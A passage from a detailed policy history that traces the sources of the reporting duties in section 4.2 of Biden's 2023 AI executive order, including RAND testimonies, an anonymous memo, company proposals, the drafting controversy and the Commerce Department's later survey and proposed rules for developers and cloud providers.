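The memo was probably written between April and July 2023. It cites a paper from April 2023 and describes a Commerce Department request for comment from that month as recent. It also refers to LLaMa as Meta's most recent powerful AI, and Meta released a successor in July. However, the memo is a shared online document, which is easy to edit later. The date range is also too wide to establish whether the memo came before or after Matheny's April testimony.

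Several clues connect the memo to RAND. Its figures of 1,000 chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters are the same as Matheny's in April. It warns that AI will hasten the spread of several kinds of weapon, "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived", and Alstott's September testimony contains almost the same sentence. Both the memo and Matheny compare AI rules to the Common Rule, the federal standard for research on human subjects.

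These clues suggest a shared author or a shared draft, but someone outside RAND could have copied from the testimony, or both RAND witnesses could have borrowed from a memo already in circulation. Other policy researchers used the same framework. The Institute for Law & AI organised its study of existing legal powers under the memo's three headings, "AI Hardware", "AI Creation" and "AI Proliferation". Because the memo is anonymous, it is too weak to establish a point alone, but it can add detail to points that the dated texts establish.

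The memo's most useful detail is its citation of the US Code section that contains section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the provision the order most likely relied on. It says the government could use that power to make companies report powerful hardware and "perhaps also" training runs, and calls this a "novel, though credible" use. Matheny's April testimony names the Act but not the section, so the idea of using the Act was public more than six months before the order.

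Matheny did not mention the Act in June, but he may not have changed his mind about it. In April he was advising on what the Defense Department could do, and in June he told the House science committee that he was keeping to actions within the committee's jurisdiction.

### From bit operations to operations

Matheny's figure for training runs went from 10^27 "bit operations" in April to 10^26 "operations" in June. Because the unit changed, this may not be a tenfold cut. Neither Matheny nor the memo defines a bit operation. The most natural reading is that it counts each operation multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The US export controls of October 2022 likewise rated chips by multiplying speed by bit length.

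On that reading, the April threshold converts as follows:

- with 16-bit numbers, 10^27 ÷ 16 = 6.25 × 10^25 operations
- with 8-bit numbers, 10^27 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^26 operations

Matheny's June threshold was therefore similar to his April one, 60 per cent higher for a 16-bit run and 20 per cent lower for an 8-bit run.

This conversion is an inference, but the memo supports it by describing 10^27 bit operations as "just beyond the current frontier". Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which would be 3.4 × 10^26 bit operations if OpenAI used 16-bit numbers. The threshold would then be about three times GPT-4's training compute, which fits the description. If "bit operation" just meant "operation", the threshold would be nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute, which is too high to fit.

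Measured in bit operations, the older unit, an H100's speed is the same at 16-bit and 8-bit precision, 1.6 × 10^16 per second. A threshold in that unit would have removed the doubt about whether a cluster of 60,000 H100s was reportable, though the owner could still have argued about whether to count sparsity.

### What the order kept and what it narrowed

The order kept the basic structure of Matheny's April proposal, in which companies report clusters, training runs and finished models to the government through one channel created under the Defense Production Act. It also kept the June figure for training runs. Matheny wanted reports on models with more than 100 billion parameters. The order instead included "at least tens of billions" of parameters in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, and required companies to report who owned and possessed the weights.

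The cluster threshold rose steeply along the way. Alstott's was ten times Matheny's, and the order's was five to ten times Alstott's. The effect is clearest in the time that a cluster right at each threshold would need to train a model with 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of top speed, with 16-bit numbers:

- Matheny's 1,000 chips, if they were H100s, would take almost eight years.
- Alstott's 10,000 H100s would take 289 days.
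- A cluster at the order's threshold would take 29 days.

Under Matheny's figures, nobody could realistically have trained a reportable model on an unreported cluster. Doing so would have taken more than nine months under Alstott's figures, but five weeks was enough under the order. Cluster reports had been a way to notice an undeclared training run, and the order's higher threshold removed most of that use.

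The order's threshold also left out the clusters that already existed. If the leaked figure of 25,000 A100s is right, the cluster that trained GPT-4 had about 8 per cent of the threshold capacity, but OpenAI would have had to report it under either RAND proposal.

The order narrowed the customer checks that Matheny had proposed. He wanted cloud providers to screen every customer, American or foreign, before it trained a large model, and proposed to require this through federal contracts. He explained the method at the June hearing, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the Common Rule, an organisation that takes federal research money has to make sure its partners follow the same standards, even in work the government does not fund. A cloud provider with a federal contract could likewise be required to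 impose safety conditions on every company that used its machines.

The order's cloud provisions rest on emergency powers over foreign transactions rather than on government contracts, though the administration could in principle have used both. According to the memo, the contract route would take at least two years, because agencies would have to write new rules and amend existing contracts. It would also miss any provider that sold nothing to the government, though few large providers were in that position.

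Matheny and Alstott also wanted duties to secure and test models, which the order replaced with duties to report on both.

### What the order dropped

Several proposals have no counterpart in section 4.2:

- licences for large clusters and for training frontier models, which Muehlhauser and the memo proposed
- tracking of individual advanced chips, from the same two texts
- security features in chips, and ways to shut down a cluster in an emergency, from Muehlhauser
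- mandatory security for models and clusters, which all the proposals included in some form
- outside assessment with the power to hold back a model, from Alstott and the memo
- customer checks that covered Americans, from Matheny and Alstott

Licensing was the largest proposal left out of the order, and it had prominent supporters. Dylan Matthews surveyed the proposals circulating in Washington in an article reposted that August by Low (2023) in *US, Other Nations Considering Regulating AI Like Atomic Energy, Weapons*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress that models above a certain level of ability should need a licence or registration, and Matheny had told the Senate, "we need a licensing regime". Matheny went further that August in a Washington Post opinion article, *Here's a simple way to regulate powerful AI models* (2023). GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative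 AI* (2023) quotes his proposal that a regulator could "track and license large concentrations of AI chips" and review models before release.

The August article shows that the reporting rules Matheny, RAND's president, described to Congress in April and June were less than he wanted. The order adopted only the part of his proposals that needed no new law, though a reader of the two testimonies alone might conclude that it adopted nearly everything he had asked for.

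Existing law is probably the main reason the order did not require licences. The Institute for Law & AI asked whether the government could build a full tracking and licensing system with its existing powers, and answered "no". Some of those powers could in theory have provided a partial substitute. For instance, the government could have used another part of the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the Institute considered such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

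Some members of Congress also doubted licensing. At the June hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that Congress often did not know enough to design a licensing system and might make mistakes. She contrasted a licence, which gives permission, with registration, which would let the government oversee a technology and let third parties audit it. Section 4.2 of the order was closer to the registration she described than to any of the proposed licences, though it did not provide for third-party audits.

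The law and these doubts do not explain as easily why the order left out chip tracking. The memo, Muehlhauser and Shavit all defended tracking, arguing that a developer could otherwise use undeclared chips to escape every other rule. Section 705 lets the government demand information, so the order could plausibly have required Nvidia to supply a list of who bought which chips.

### Reporting now, chip controls later

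In April and June, Matheny called for the government to require reports immediately, but he listed controls built into chips among research moonshots, alongside general methods for testing whether an AI system is safe. The chip controls would prevent anyone from developing large models without safeguards. The division between immediate reporting and later hardware controls therefore existed at least six months before the order.

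Muehlhauser did not accept it. Writing in the same week, he proposed that the government require security features on the most advanced chips. He thought chipmakers could add many of the functions to chips already in use through firmware updates, although features built into the silicon would be harder to tamper with. He acknowledged that none of his twelve ideas was detailed enough to implement immediately. Even Matheny made an exception for exports, where he suggested licensing harmless uses of chips that the government could slow down remotely if necessary.

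The six recommendations that RAND's Alstott made in September no longer included anything about chip features. The subject did come up at his hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired it, wanted Congress eventually to restrict all AI hardware to running fundamentally safe systems. Dewey Murdick, the director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replied that there was "no clear direction of how that could even be implemented" and that it needed basic research. Hassan's idea was more ambitious than Shavit's, because blocking unsafe models requires a test of whether a model is safe, while Shavit's chip only keeps a record. Still, Murdick's answer would have given senators little reason to think hardware was ready for regulation.

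Obscurity does not explain why the order did not adopt Shavit's plan. Matthews had described the plan to general readers in August, including its weight snapshots, training records and monitoring of chip sales. His article does not prove that anyone drafting the order had read the plan, but people who followed AI policy in Washington could easily have known of it.

Section 4.2 required the reports but did not fund the moonshot, though one would expect the order to do both if its drafters shared Matheny's view. The closest provision, in another section, supports privacy-enhancing technologies. The order defines these to include secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs (a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it). Researchers hoped to use both to verify training runs, but the order supported them as ways to protect personal data and did not mention using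 them to monitor AI developers.

### Alstott's six recommendations

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has claimed that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order's text does not bear this out.

1. **Clusters.** Alstott wanted owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips to report them, secure them against cyberattack, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. The order required reports, at a much higher threshold. It set no security standard for cluster owners and proposed customer rules for foreigners only.
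2. **Security of models.** Alstott suggested that developers of models above 10^26 operations should have to protect them during and after training, and that the duty should also bind whoever ran the hardware. The order used the same number, but developers only had to report what protection they had.
3. **Independent assessment.** Alstott compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Assessors would examine a model before, during and after training, and the government could hold it back until the developer had fixed any serious problems. Under the order, developers reported the results of their own tests. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological and other threats, but no developer had to submit a model to them.
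4. **A safe harbour.** Companies and government bodies would be able to share safety problems with each other under legal protection. The order created no such protection. It did set up a board of outside experts to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure.
5. **Customer checks for gene synthesis.** Alstott wanted companies that sell made-to-order DNA, or machines for making it, to verify who their customers are. In section 4.4, the order told the White House science office to write a screening framework that included checks on customers. Sellers did not have to follow it, but researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from those that did.
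6. **Screening of DNA orders.** Alstott proposed that sellers check every sequence of more than about 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, for its potential to cause disease. The framework in section 4.4 covered this too, with the same reliance on federal funding. The order set no minimum length.

The order therefore adopted none of the six proposals in full. It adopted substantial parts of the first, second, fifth and sixth. It covered testing, as the third proposed, but did not require the testing to be independent or include a power to stop a release. It left out the fourth. Cruz's claim is closest to true if "adopted" means "addressed the same subject", because the order did that for five of the six.

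Alstott would not have expected an executive order to deliver the third. He told the senators that no part of the government had clear authority over an AI system that would predictably kill millions of people, and that Congress needed to give some agency the power to stop its release. Biden had more power to act on the fourth. The Institute for Law & AI points out that section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The administration, which used the same Act to make developers report, could have used section 708 to let them share safety information.

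### What matching text can prove

Matheny and Alstott testified before the finished order existed, so they cannot have taken their figures from it. They could still have taken them from conversations with officials who were working on the order, or from ideas they had met while in government themselves. Their testimony is therefore not necessarily the source of the order's figures, even though it came first.

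A match between a proposal and the order is stronger evidence of influence when it is less likely to have happened by chance. The figure of 10^26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who wanted a round number above every existing model could have chosen it. Alstott described the figure as several times larger than any AI system made before.

The order's reliance on the Defense Production Act is stronger evidence of RAND's influence, because continuous reporting was an unusual use of section 705. But officials already knew about the section without RAND, since BIS had long used it for industry surveys and had surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

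Reports on clusters, runs and models, the Defense Production Act, customer checks by cloud providers and the figure of 10^26 all appear in Matheny's two testimonies and again in the order. This combination is harder to explain by chance than any one of its parts. But the choices were not independent of each other, because an administration that wanted information about AI training, had no new law to rely on, and accepted compute as the measure would have arrived at several of them anyway.

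Another possibility is that Matheny and the order's drafters both drew on the same work by experts, much of it unpublished. Muehlhauser wrote that none of his ideas were original and that experts were already drafting details for most of them.

None of these proposals contains the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data, its condition that a cluster's network exceed 100 Gbit/s, or its use of operations per second to measure a cluster's computing capacity. So even if RAND supplied the outline of section 4.2, it did not supply the whole section in these documents.

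The closest match in wording is between the memo and Alstott's testimony, which share a distinctive sentence almost word for word. Either someone copied the sentence or the same person wrote it in both documents. Section 4.2 shares figures and categories with the RAND testimonies, but no distinctive sentence.

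## Accounts of how the order was drafted

RAND advised the White House on the executive order before Biden signed it. RAND and its critics agree on that but disagree about how much its staff contributed. No drafts are public, so the evidence comes from press reports, interviews with officials, and a senator's letter attacking the order.

### RAND's part in the drafting

Brendan Bordelon reported RAND's role in Politico in December 2023, in *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. His sources were a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an unnamed AI researcher. Senator Ted Cruz summarised the article in a September 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Matheny said days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. Cruz also wrote that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had supplied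 "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because officials can treat an expert's full draft as a first suggestion and rewrite it. Matheny's remark is good evidence that RAND took part, even if a think tank's president has some reason to overstate its influence in front of his staff. The evidence for how much RAND wrote is weaker, since it seems to depend largely on one unnamed person.

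Section 4 also covers much more than the reporting duties, including the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the subject of two of Alstott's six recommendations to the Senate. RAND could therefore have drafted much of section 4 but little of section 4.2, which contains the reporting duties.

Alstott had been writing policy text for officials. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published shortly before the order, describes an email he sent on 19 April 2023, the day of Matheny's Senate testimony. He attached a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final.

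Alstott may therefore have written the unsigned memo on licence requirements. The subject and date fit, and the proposal's phrase "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI resembles the memo's heading "AI Proliferation". If the two documents are the same, congressional staff had a version of the memo more than six months before the order. That would show what RAND's staff were proposing to Congress, but not what they later sent to the White House.

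### Cruz's questions to RAND

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He accused the administration of using the order to control what Americans could see and share online, and said that RAND had close ties to companies that benefited from the order. The charge about online speech does not fit section 4.2, which required companies to report on training, weights, security and tests for dangerous abilities.

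Cruz asked RAND to:

- explain in detail its role in drafting the order
- name everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised federal officials about it before publication
- name the people it had hired from the federal government since the order, and any staff whom another organisation had also paid since January 2021
- list its federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation since January 2021

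Senator Cruz also asked RAND for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). His letter adds nothing about the drafting to what Politico had reported nine months earlier. Cruz requested the missing information in his first question and gave RAND until 27 September to reply, but no reply appears to be public.

### From research centres to the White House and back

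Matheny, Alstott and Ben Buchanan all worked in the Biden White House. Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI from June 2023, came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as did Matheny. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which accompanied his House testimony, lists him as CSET's founding director and a former director of the intelligence agencies' research-funding body. He then led White House policy on technology and national security before joining RAND in July 2022. Alstott worked with him in the White House and also moved to RAND.

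The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used freedom-of-information records to describe how Matheny recruited Buchanan. Matheny relied on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so CSET's donors did not pay for his White House work.

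Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no laws or ethics rules while in government, and that he took orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. According to the article, Buchanan played a large part in the export controls on chips, but it contains no new evidence about who drafted section 4.2.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that a small group of officials arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI. He attributed this view, which he shared, to two developments in 2020: research on scaling laws and OpenAI's GPT-3 model. In the summer of 2020, he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should concentrate on computing power instead of data.

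Buchanan was discussing export controls, but officials who held this view would naturally have chosen compute as the measure for reporting too, even without RAND's advice. His account is the clearest first-hand evidence that research influenced people who later worked on the order, but the research he cites is about why larger models perform better, not how a government could verify a training run. Buchanan disclosed that he now does some advising for Anthropic, whose founders worked on the scaling-laws paper.

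### Open Philanthropy's money

According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. It also gave CSET $55 million before the centre launched in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, almost all of the centre's funding.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. In September 2023, Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. RAND described him as a "financially disinterested trustee".

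Critics see undue influence in these connections. In 2024, Cruz asked four agencies for records of staff they had borrowed from outside organisations to carry out the order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding* (2024). He argued that such staff could shape policy to suit their organisations' funders. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would adopt the network's priorities without noticing the conflicts of interest. Other critics told Politico that licences would protect the leading companies from competition.

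In the other account, officials asked experts for ordinary technical advice, and the experts' donors did not influence it. Hiday said RAND's guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the largest models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller companies. The *Washington Examiner* acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

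Little in the order suggests that RAND's advice served Anthropic's financial interests. The order required no licences, and its duties fell mainly on the largest developers. Open Philanthropy more plausibly had a slower influence. It helped pay for the group of experts whom officials consulted, and this probably affected which risks those officials heard about most. Buchanan held his views on computing power well before the 2023 grants to RAND, but by then CSET had already opened with Open Philanthropy's money.

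The same funding makes some outside commentary on the order less independent than it looks. CNAS also received Open Philanthropy grants, including one in 2020 for Scharre's work.

### Bruce Reed's office

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the order's creation, according to Politico's profile of him, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Reed was a longtime Democratic policy adviser who had worked on children's online safety and California's privacy law. He chaired meetings on AI that were scheduled three times a week and regularly attended by the heads of economic, national security and science policy.

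Reed told Politico that a meeting in spring 2023 with Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology had hardened his views. Harris campaigns against the harms of social media. Reed's own examples of harm were voice cloning, scams and the loss of trust. He said he also worried about home-made bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

These priorities fit the order as a whole better than they fit section 4.2, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The profile describes the administration's national security officials as focused mainly on hostile states and terrorists, and its economic officials as worried about holding back American companies. Section 4.2 reads as if the security officials wrote it within limits the economic officials could accept, but this is an inference from the text, since the profile does not say who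 wrote each part.

### The companies' own proposals

The leading AI companies were another source of the same ideas. In May 2023, the White House invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic to a meeting and asked them to return in a month with proposed rules. Reed's office worked with the companies on a text, and in July the White House announced voluntary commitments.

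Buchanan said in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that the companies had promised to have independent testers red-team their systems before release and to publish reports on them. The order "built on that", he said, by using the Defense Production Act to get much more detailed test results for the government. His account explains the duty to report test results without relying on RAND, but it does not explain the reports on clusters or the thresholds, which are not among the commitments he described.

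Several companies had gone further on their own. OpenAI wanted governments to have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", according to the collection *AI labs statements on governance*. In May 2023, OpenAI also suggested tracking computing power as part of international oversight of the most advanced AI. The same month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published *Governing AI* (2023), a plan that called for a new agency to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them, as OnMSFT reported. In July, in addition to the joint commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to support licensing and wider know-your-customer duties.

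Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), which it sent to NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, in June, came closest to the order's reporting duty on developers. It proposed a confidential government registry in which developers would enter large training runs before starting them. Each entry would include the type of model, the computing infrastructure, the expected completion date and the safety plans. Anthropic also wanted developers to disclose the methods and results of their tests. The agency received roughly 1,447 comments (NTIA 2023), so there is no particular reason to think the order's drafters worked from Anthropic's.

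| Part of section 4.2 | Earlier public proposals |
|---|---|
| Reports on planned and current training runs | OpenAI, Matheny, Anthropic |
| Results of red-team tests | Anthropic, the voluntary commitments |
| Reports on large clusters | Matheny; Microsoft wanted licences for data centres |
| Checks on cloud customers | Matheny, Microsoft |
| Reporting under the Defense Production Act | Matheny |
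| A threshold of 10^26 operations | Matheny |

RAND and the companies that would have to report shared the broad idea that developers should tell the government about large training runs, so RAND's distinctive contribution, if it made one, was probably the legal basis and the numerical threshold. These sources of the idea were not fully independent, though. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

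### Reasons officials gave

Officials most often attributed the order's limits to their lack of legal power. On the day Biden signed it, a senior official told reporters that he had instructed his team to "pull every lever". The official added that the administration had no executive authority to make companies watermark AI-generated content, according to MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO*.

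Buchanan gave the same explanation in 2024 for the lack of security requirements. Asked about the security of AI systems, he mentioned a debate over new powers to require it and said, "We don't have those authorities right now." This is the best first-hand explanation of why developers had to report their security measures but did not have to meet a security standard.

He gave a different kind of reason why the order did not limit what companies could build, saying the administration did not want to end up "unduly limiting the potential of AI". He was not asked directly about licences, but his answer suggests that officials might have hesitated to require them even if they had had the power to do so. According to CIO Dive, another official said the White House had not considered restricting systems already available to the public.

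The podcast's host asked Buchanan whether he knew where all the chips were. He said he did not, and that "we're not in the business of spying on all the chips in the world". He made the remark in passing while discussing exports to China, but it suggests little enthusiasm for the kind of chip directory that Shavit proposed. When the host later asked whether companies were telling him everything, Buchanan replied, "I'm sure no company is telling the government everything."

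So at least one senior official expected the companies not to be fully open. But no official appears to have explained publicly why section 4.2 included no inspections, audits or chip-based checks of what the companies reported.

### Reasons outsiders have inferred

The most common inference is that legal caution limited what the order required. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, quotes Helen Toner of CSET, who attended a White House briefing on the order and thought the order had reached the limits of presidential power. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, called the use of the Defense Production Act to compel disclosure already "very aggressive" and thought using it to act against developers of unsafe models would be a stretch. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation disagreed and believed the Act was broad enough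 for the government to stop a model's release.

Blanchard's warning may explain why the order omitted inspections, even though section 705 mentions them. An administration already stretching the law to get reports might not have wanted to give companies another reason to sue. Almost all of the companies were cooperating voluntarily, and Blanchard did not expect them to challenge a duty to report, but they might have challenged government inspections of their data centres.

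Industry opposition does less to explain why the order left out licensing, because Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for it. Anthropic was less keen, and its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". Chip-based controls would have affected Nvidia. Buchanan recalled that Nvidia was unhappy with the export controls, but the administration imposed them anyway, so Nvidia's objections alone would not have ruled out further rules.

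Time and technical readiness are also inferences, and they explain only why the order did not require chip-based checks at once.

The government may also have lacked the staff to check reports. Buchanan called BIS "chronically underfunded", though he rejected the argument that the United States could not enforce its export controls. He said the administration had hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build up its capacity on AI. Most would have arrived after the order, however, and BIS would have needed its own technical staff to inspect data centres or test training records.

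## The rulemaking record: how Commerce carried out the duties

BIS first asked AI developers for the information listed in section 4.2 through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It proposed a permanent rule eight months later. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register, is the official account of the survey and the proposed rule.

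### The survey of January 2024

BIS regularly surveys industries that matter to national defence on behalf of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies. Most of these surveys cover employment, finances, production and supply chains. BIS sent the AI survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

BIS could survey companies without a new regulation, so it could act within the order's 90 days. But it could only survey companies it knew about, so a developer that had kept its plans secret would not have received the questions. Companies that owned large clusters but developed no models apparently would not have received them either, although the order also covered those companies.

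Section 705 of the Defense Production Act also keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Companies had good reason to want this, because the answers covered unreleased models and security measures. But confidentiality also meant that an employee or cloud provider who could have spotted a false answer would probably never see it.

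### The proposed rule for developers and cluster owners

In September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly reports. The rule would have applied to US companies and their foreign branches, US citizens and permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres counted as companies. The procedure had four steps:

1. Every quarter, anyone conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months would notify BIS by email.
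2. BIS would send questions about the training and its security, the ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one.
4. If it then had no reportable activity, it would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

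The required topics did not include a cluster's location or computing power, both of which the order had told owners to disclose. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive.

Quarterly reporting would not always have given the government advance notice. In the earlier example, 40,000 H100s took about 72 days to perform 10^26 operations. If a company decided on such a run just after the 15 April notification and started on 1 May, it could finish on 12 July, three days before the next notification was due. Most developers plan their largest runs further ahead, so the April notification would usually have included them.

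BIS kept the order's main thresholds but changed several of the details:

| Detail | The order | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Sparsity in a chip's rated speed | Not specified | Excluded |
| One multiplication plus one addition | Not specified | Two operations |
| Fine-tuning | Not specified | Counts as training |
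| Models trained mainly on biological data | Report above 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |

BIS gave no reason for tripling the network speed threshold. The change would have exempted a cluster whose machines were connected at 200 Gbit/s, however many chips it had. Dropping the single-site condition could have brought more clusters under the rule. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres might have had to report them as one cluster if a fast enough link joined them. But the rule still referred to "data center networking", so the company could have argued that a link between two sites did not count.

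The rule settled one dispute over chip speeds by excluding sparsity. A cluster of 40,000 H100s would not have been reportable, because it reached the threshold only if sparsity counted. But the rule did not specify whether to use a chip's 8-bit or 16-bit speed, so it was still unclear whether a cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been reportable.

The definition of training covered pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and BIS defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns from data. But BIS did not say whether to add up the operations used in each stage. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same number for reinforcement learning could have called them two separate runs, each below the threshold.

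BIS also simplified the test for which models to report. A company would have had to notify BIS of any AI model above 10^26 training operations, without first deciding whether it was a dual-use foundation model. BIS's follow-up questions would then have dealt with that narrower category.

In the proposal, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and cited a survey of large models that Epoch AI had published in April 2024. This is direct evidence that officials used research on training compute, but it does not show that Epoch AI influenced the threshold, because the citation supports a statement about existing models. The counting rule matches the way researchers count operations when they multiply parameters by training data, but BIS described it only as an industry convention.

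BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It expected reporting to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. That is roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Even if BIS underestimated the hours several times over, the cost would have been very small compared with that of a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

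### How BIS would have found a false report

The proposed rule let BIS question a company's answers in two ways, by returning incomplete ones or by asking for clarification. Either might have exposed a careless mistake or an inconsistency, but a company with a consistent false account could have repeated it.

A missing report would have been harder to find, because BIS would have sent questions only to companies that had already notified it. The quarterly confirmations would have helped BIS notice if a company stopped reporting, but to find a company that had never filed, officials would have needed a tip, a news story or a public announcement of the model.

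BIS quoted the Defense Production Act's provisions on inspecting records and premises and on taking sworn testimony, but proposed to use only the Act's power to require reports. The proposed rule had no penalty clause of its own and would have relied on whatever penalties already applied to BIS surveys.

In its September 2024 proposal, BIS answered several of the researchers' questions about how to count training compute, but not how to check a company's count. Almost a year had passed since the order, so the 90-day deadline cannot explain why BIS proposed no audits. It could have required developers to keep their training logs for later inspection, which needs no special chips.

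### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act so that American industry could supply the country's defence. Section 705 allows the president to collect information only as "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. Critics of the reporting rules objected on legal grounds that the administration was using a defence supply law to supervise commercial software. They argued that a chatbot sold to the public has little to do with military production, and that quarterly reports with no end date are closer to regulation than to a survey.

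The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule gave this objection some support. It described the information as vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like the aim of a safety regulator than of an agency studying whether industry can supply the armed forces. Charles Blanchard, the former Air Force lawyer, had already called compelled disclosure a very aggressive use of the Act.

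The government's reply, set out in the Federal Register, starts from the wording of the law. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS then connected each part of the reports to that purpose:

- **Number of developers:** makers of military equipment already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies can supply more capable models.
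- **Test results:** a model that behaves unpredictably could cause fatal accidents in military equipment.
- **Security measures:** the armed forces cannot rely on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate.
- **Dangerous abilities:** if adversaries could use such models to develop weapons, the government may need to invest in defences.

The reply is convincing on the first three points, because a buyer of military equipment would want to know who makes a component, whether it works and whether an enemy can sabotage it. The fourth is weaker, because it concerns a threat from the models rather than their supply to the armed forces. But even on that point, the Act lets the president decide what is necessary.

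The objection would have been much stronger if BIS had proposed a rule that set safety standards or stopped a company from releasing a model. Its proposed rule never became binding, so the survey was the only requirement companies could have challenged.

### The proposed rule for cloud providers

Commerce published its cloud proposal on 29 January 2024, three days after its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out the survey. The proposal, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined a customer-identification scheme with reports on AI training. The scheme came mainly from an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers. Commerce had asked for comments on that order in September 2021 and received 21.

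The government had decided to require cloud providers to identify their customers more than two years before Egan and Heim published their know-your-customer scheme for AI. Biden's order extended the checks to customers of foreign resellers and added the reporting requirement for AI training, so any influence from AI research is more likely in those additions than in the basic idea of identifying customers.

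Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme. The provider would collect from all customers the details that Biden's order listed for resellers' customers, such as names and IP addresses, but verify the identities of foreign customers only. It would also identify each customer's beneficial owners, defined much as in Egan and Heim's scheme. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed or a customer last used it, and certify every year that the programme was up to date.

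Foreign resellers would have needed similar programmes. A provider that knew a reseller had not corrected serious failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

The reports on AI training went well beyond the order's minimum, which was the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Within 15 days of a covered transaction, or of learning about one, the provider would have to report:

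- the foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses
- the estimated number of operations in the run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the main type of AI chip
- how the model's weights would be protected, and any thefts of weights or similar incidents in the past four years

A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to the American provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

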